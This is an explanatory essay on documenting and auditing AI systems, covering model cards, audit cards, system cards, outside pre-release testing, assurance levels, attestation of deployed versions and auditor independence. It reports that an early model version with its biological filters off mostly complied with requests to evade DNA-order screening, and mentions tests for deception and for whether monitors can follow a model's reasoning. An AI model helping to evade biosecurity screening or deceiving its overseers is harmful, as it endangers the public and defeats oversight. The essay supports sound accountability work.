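The journalists' worry applies much less to documents that anyone can read. The résumé researcher could read a published model card without signing an agreement or relying on the maker's goodwill. She could also run her first tests before reading it, so the maker's account didn't influence where she looked.

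Testers need to keep records too. Gerchick and colleagues suggest that auditors could be required to publish a datasheet or model card describing the data they used and the cut-offs employers had set. The employer that tested the screener on 1,000 of its own applicants would need only one page to record the version, the dates, the jobs, the cut-off of 85 and how many applicants did not state their sex. Without that page, a manager who found the results two years later would know that men and women had once passed at nearly the same rate, but not whether this was true of the product the company was still using.

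## Joining the two: independent checks of what developers write

Several proposals use documents to guide tests or have testers document their own work. The largest AI companies already publish documents that combine their own claims with test results from outsiders.

### Documents as evidence in an internal audit

Raji and colleagues proposed a five-stage audit for a company's own auditors to carry out before a product launch. The auditors collect or write documents at every stage:

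| Stage | What the auditors do | Main documents |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Establish what the product is for and which of the company's principles apply | Ethical review, social impact assessment |
| Mapping | Find out who built what, interview them and start listing ways the product could fail | Map of the people involved, failure analysis |
| Artifact collection | Gather the development records and note what is missing | Checklist, model cards, datasheets |
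| Testing | Try to provoke the most serious failures | Test results, chart of risks by likelihood and severity |
| Reflection | Compare the results with the principles and agree on what to fix | Plan for fixes, design history file, summary report |

Model cards and datasheets come before testing so that auditors can use them to choose the tests. Raji and colleagues give the invented example of a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles. The datasheet for the training photographs shows a fairly even split between women and men (58% and 42%), but about 78% of the people are 45 or younger, so an auditor has reason to test the booth on older customers. In the example, the tests find worse performance for some underrepresented groups, and the company could respond by retraining the model on more varied photographs. An invented case can't show how often documents lead auditors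 to real faults, but the same reasoning applies to the résumé screener. Its maker reports results only for sex but lists race and career breaks as factors that may affect scores, so an auditor would probably test those two first.

If a document is missing, the auditors can write it themselves or require the product team to write it. The records then go into a design history file, an idea from medical device regulation. The file should let someone reconstruct the main decisions, and outside auditors could use it too.

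Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal auditors share interests with the company they audit, and that audits could become a way to manage its reputation. The auditors also judge the product against principles that the company itself has declared. If the screener's maker had promised only to treat men and women equally, its auditors could approve the product without testing for racial bias, although the social impact assessment might still raise the issue.

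### Documents about the tests

*Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposed a document to accompany the results of an evaluation. In each of its six fields, the testers should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit limitations.

| Field | What the testers report | What a reader can't judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Their expertise and background | Whether they were competent, and what biases they might have |
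| What | The goal, the part of the system tested and what would make the result out of date | Whether the result applies to the product in use today |
| How | The procedure and how to interpret the scores | Whether the test measures what the testers claim |
| Access and resources | Type of access, time, computing power and money | How hard the testers were able to look |
| Integrity | Who chose them, who paid them and on what terms | Whether they had a reason to be lenient |
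| Review | Who checked the work and how to report errors | Whether anyone else has looked for mistakes |

Staufer and colleagues compared this template with 20 evaluation reports on leading models, written by developers and outside testers between 2023 and early 2025. They scored each field from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The reports averaged 1.25 for what the testers evaluated and 1.15 for how they evaluated it, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for integrity. Seven specified the testers' access or resources. Three described how the testers were chosen, their conflicts of interest or their contracts, and those details were usually about people hired to provide a human comparison. None stated what would make its results out of date.

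A reader of most of these reports therefore couldn't tell whether a clean result came from two days with the public product or three months with the company's records. But the scores measure only how much the testers disclosed, so testers who admitted that nobody had reviewed their work, and explained why, could get full marks for review.

*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025), a separate proposal from Meta, documents the test itself. It has 27 questions in five groups, some mandatory and others optional.

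| Group | What the test's creators record | Omission it should prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Context | Who made the test, when and for what purpose | Using a test designed for research to approve a product |
| Scope | The abilities and properties it measures | Comparing two tests of "reasoning" that measure different things |
| Structure | Where the questions and correct answers came from, and how many there are | Overlooking that a model may have trained on the questions |
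| Method | Who or what judges the answers, and the procedure | Treating a language model's opinion as a fact |
| Alignment (here meaning reliability and validity) | How the creators checked the test, and its known weaknesses | Relying on a score that changes with the wording of the prompt |

One of the sample factsheets covers MT-Bench, in which the language model GPT-4 compares chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Readers can't tell from a chatbot's score alone that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences 80% of the time and tended to favour certain writing styles.

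Many people can run the same test, so many model cards can link to one Eval Factsheet, whereas an audit card describes a single audit. A factsheet for the university researcher's test of the screener would explain the paired names. Her audit card would record that she had black-box access, took no money from the maker and never learned which version she was testing.

Both documents take time to write, which Staufer and colleagues acknowledge could burden small organisations. Readers also have to trust the authors, as with a model card, though an audit card identifies someone else to hold responsible.

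### Who tested what in two system cards

The system cards that AI companies publish for their most capable models contain some material from outsiders. These are examples from two OpenAI cards of late 2026:

| | GPT-6 Astra (3 September) | GPT-6.2 (17 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Statements by OpenAI | Training data, use of the model inside the company | Training data, use inside the company, analysis of possible threats |
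| Tests by OpenAI | Attempts to bypass safeguards, deception in programming tasks, whether monitors can follow the model's reasoning | Predicting the results of biology experiments, inventing methods in computational biology |
| Tests by outsiders | UK AISI on alignment and monitoring, Apollo Research on alignment | Sequitur Research on laboratory automation |

The chapters on alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) run from page 20 to page 70, and about three of those 50 pages cover tests by UK AISI and Apollo Research. Page counts are a crude measure, since a short outside test can be worth more than a long internal one, but most of the evidence in these chapters comes from OpenAI.

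For a test in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics and asked the model to predict whether each experiment would support a given hypothesis (Turner, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, 2026). The test doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the data came from outsiders but OpenAI designed the test. Keeping the results private makes it less likely that the model had memorised them, but it also stops readers from repeating the test.

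Outside testers sometimes publish their own accounts. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI gave the biosecurity organisation access to the model on 26 October. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November, four days before the model's release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance out of the model, but SecureBio chose the methods.

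SecureBio tested versions of the model with different safeguards. One set of requests asked for help evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. The model refused every request with all the production safeguards on, but an early version refused only 2.1% with the separate filters for biological content turned off. Previous models had refused all of them under the same conditions. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the filters.

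This is good evidence that an outside test can improve a product before release. It also shows why access matters, because someone testing the public product would have seen the filters work and missed the weakness behind them.

The same kind of access makes some results easy to misread. The early version that SecureBio tested scored about 61% on a test of practical virology, compared with 21.6% for human experts, but this excludes questions the model refused to answer. The score measures the model's knowledge, and a member of the public would get less help. The UK government's testers at AISI make a similar point in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), since they tested hacking ability with the safeguards disabled.

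OpenAI decides what goes into its system cards. AISI and SecureBio published their reports on their own websites, on 1 and 2 December respectively, so readers didn't have to rely on OpenAI's summary. But the reports came out about two weeks after the model's release, too late for anyone deciding on the first day whether to use it.

### Outsiders inside the company

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, following a similar pledge from Anthropic. Days later, more than 100 researchers and leaders of testing organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories asked companies to use several evaluating organisations, give evaluators the same access as the company's senior risk assessors, protect them from retaliation, and let them keep editorial control.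 Companies could request redactions for reasons such as security and privacy, but only for a limited time.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce, a non-profit, says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will work at OpenAI for six weeks. They will examine whether the company's internal alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation, then report to the company and the public. This is a direct check on what a developer writes, because results from tests like these fill much of a system card.

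NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of the promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the programme doesn't provide employee-level access, but he welcomes the choice of assessors and notes that OpenAI set it up voluntarily. He also thinks it plausibly meets OpenAI's weaker commitments under the White House Accord, which covers independent assessments.

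Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could exploit. But if the assessors then published only the final result, readers would never learn that the company's own checks had missed something. SecureBio avoided this by reporting both the 2.1% and the 100%.

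### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues argue that publishing more information can't by itself justify trust in the most capable AI systems and their developers. Some details have to stay confidential, such as those that would help someone steal a model, and others mean little to people without technical training. Outsiders also have good reason to doubt a company that checks its own work. Financial auditors handle a similar problem by examining private records and publishing a conclusion that investors can use.

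A company could abuse this argument by calling embarrassing facts confidential. The wide gap between IBM's and xAI's scores on the Transparency Index suggests that companies can often disclose more than they do. But even a very open company would have to keep some security details private, so the argument supports audits in addition to publication and gives no reason to publish less.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because an audit of one well-behaved public model could be accurate but misleading. The company might be using a riskier model internally or storing its models where thieves could copy them.

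They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Each higher level involves more access and less reliance on the company's own claims. The dates are their forecasts from January 2026, and all but the first depend on investment.

| Level | Access | What the auditors still take on trust | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; several versions of a system through black-box access, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Already in use |
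| AAL-2, moderate | At least several months; partial access to models' internals, samples of training and test logs, unredacted safety documents, staff interviews | That the samples are representative and the company isn't actively deceiving them | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models and training data, continuous monitoring, the right to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
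| AAL-4, very high | Permanent; logs that reveal tampering, checks on computer chips, surprise inspections, several independent teams | That well-studied cryptography has no unknown flaw and nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The wording of an auditor's conclusion should change with the level. After an AAL-1 audit, she might report that she found no evidence of a dangerous ability in three weeks of testing. After an AAL-2 audit, she could add that she had repeated some of the company's own tests, which helps expose selective reporting, and got the same results. Only an AAL-4 audit should satisfy someone who believes the company would exploit any chance to cheat. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments might one day need this level to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

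They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. SecureBio had about two and a half weeks from first access to final report, which is closest to AAL-1. Transluce's pilot goes deeper because its staff will work inside OpenAI, but six weeks on one group of tests is less than the months of broader work that AAL-2 requires.

Cost is an obvious objection. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. A $1 million audit would cost a company with annual revenue of $500 million 0.2% of that revenue. If the screener's maker had annual revenue of $5 million, even the cheapest audit would cost 6% of it. However, the proposal covers only frontier developers. An auditor could learn a lot about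 the screener from a few days of recounting the 10,000 test applications.

The levels also partly address audit washing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of assessments could protect AI companies more than people. If every report had to state its level, a company couldn't present three weeks of black-box testing as proof of safety. But a customer who had never heard of the four levels might find "AAL-1 assured" impressive, so the report would also need to list what the auditors had not examined.

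### Is the tested system the one in use?

An auditor can test one version of the screener while employers use another. The maker might dishonestly prepare a special version for the audit, or it might update the product the following week. With a hosted service, the auditor usually can't see which files are running on the company's servers.

A file hash solves part of the problem. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and changing a single number in the file produces a completely different string. For a widely used function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If the auditor publishes the hash of the model file she tested, an employer with its own copy can calculate its copy's hash and compare the two. This works well for open-weight models, but an employer that uses the screener through a website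 has no file to check, and the maker could show the employer the right hash while running a different model.

A hash also covers only the files that go into it. SecureBio found that turning off filters outside the model sharply cut refusals on one task, and a hash of the model alone would miss that change. Brundage and colleagues call changes like this "configuration drift". For the screener, the record would need to include the text extractor, its settings and the cut-off score as well as the model.

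Signed records let others hold the maker to what it says. Each time the maker changes the product, it records the date and the new hashes and signs the entry with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the maker signed the entry and that nobody has altered it since. If each entry also includes the hash of the previous one, the maker can't rewrite the March entry without changing every later one, and an auditor who kept the latest hash would notice. The rejected applicant could then prove which version the maker claimed to be using, though the signature wouldn't prove that the claim was true.

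Hardware attestation addresses that weakness by having a computer chip report what is running:

1. As the server starts, the chip records hashes of the software it loads, and that software records the hash of the model file.
2. The checker sends a random number. The chip signs it together with the hashes, using a secret key protected inside the chip. The random number prevents the company from replaying an old answer.
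3. The checker uses the chip manufacturer's certificate to verify the signature, then compares the hashes with those from the audit.

The checker still has to trust the manufacturer and assume that nobody has tampered with the chip. She also needs to know that customers' requests go to the server she checked, because a company could run the system it describes on that server and a different one on the servers its customers use. At AAL-4, auditors would therefore take some chips apart to look for tampering and offer rewards to staff who reported undeclared computers.

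Parts of this technology already exist. Brundage and colleagues report that OpenMined, with Anthropic and UK AISI, has tested software that uses protected areas on Nvidia chips to let an evaluator and a company each keep their material secret during a test. The tests so far have used only small systems that aren't in public use.

A method that takes fewer resources is to compare the audited model's answers with the public service's, as tools that detect changes to hosted models do. Suppose the audited model answers "yes" to an ambiguous question 70% of the time. An auditor who asks the public service the same question 100 times should get about 70 yeses, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.7 × 0.3) = 4.6. If she gets 50, which is more than four standard deviations below 70, the service almost certainly isn't running the same model with the same settings. A result close to 70 is weaker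 evidence that the models match, because a different model could answer that question similarly, so she would need to ask many questions. Brundage and colleagues include statistical signatures of this kind in AAL-2.

Versions that match now may later differ. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with a list of the conditions under which it holds, and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

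### Who pays the auditors and who chooses the questions

An auditor who depends on a company for money has a reason to avoid upsetting it. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard contracts make it harder for companies to shop around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between an AI company and an auditing firm. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to pay the auditor.

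The AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce founded and chairs according to Transluce's *Governance*, published a standard for independent evaluations called AEF-1 in December 2025. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) objects that its checklist covers whether evaluators work for the company at the time of the evaluation, but not recent jobs or pending job offers. By contrast, the journal *PNAS* asks its authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman points to an assessment of Anthropic in which one evaluator was discussing a job with the company, but the answer on the checklist was still "No" because the question didn't cover such discussions. His evidence comes from the assessors' own published disclosures, so they hadn't hidden the conflict.

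Longer disclosure periods would be easy to add. Bak-Coleman's other worry, that evaluators may soften their findings to be invited back, is harder to address because it applies even to those who take no money. As long as companies choose who gets access, evaluators known for harsh reports can lose theirs.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. If that body also assigned evaluators to companies, they would be less likely to lose their next job over a harsh report. The evaluators would still need supervision. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a loophole in the White House agreement because it does not answer "who audits the AI auditors?", though she has an interest in the outcome because her firm sells accredited AI assurance. Brundage and colleagues suggest a non-profit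 supervisor, modelled on the body that oversees company auditors in the United States, which could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The government would have final approval of the supervisor's standards. Brundage and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since the group includes staff of three of the four organisations that OpenAI chose as assessors.

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, objects on more basic grounds, arguing that audits entrench the industry's power. Better payment rules wouldn't remove this danger. Companies could still influence which questions auditors ask, large firms could afford audits that smaller competitors couldn't, and a favourable report could make a product seem acceptable to people who might otherwise have opposed it. Arguing about the screener's impact ratio also takes time away from asking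 whether employers should use software like this at all.

Supporters of audits can reply that, without them, the public would have to rely even more on what companies say about themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter describes embedded evaluations as an addition to wider public disclosure and access for independent researchers, and Raji and colleagues allow for an audit that ends with the company abandoning the product. These replies make a convincing case for audits, but they don't fully answer AI Now. If the screener's maker writes the standard for an audit, the audit will probably focus on error rates. Lawmakers could instead set a minimum impact ratio or ban automatic rejection, and an auditor with access to employers' records could then check whether employers were following those rules.
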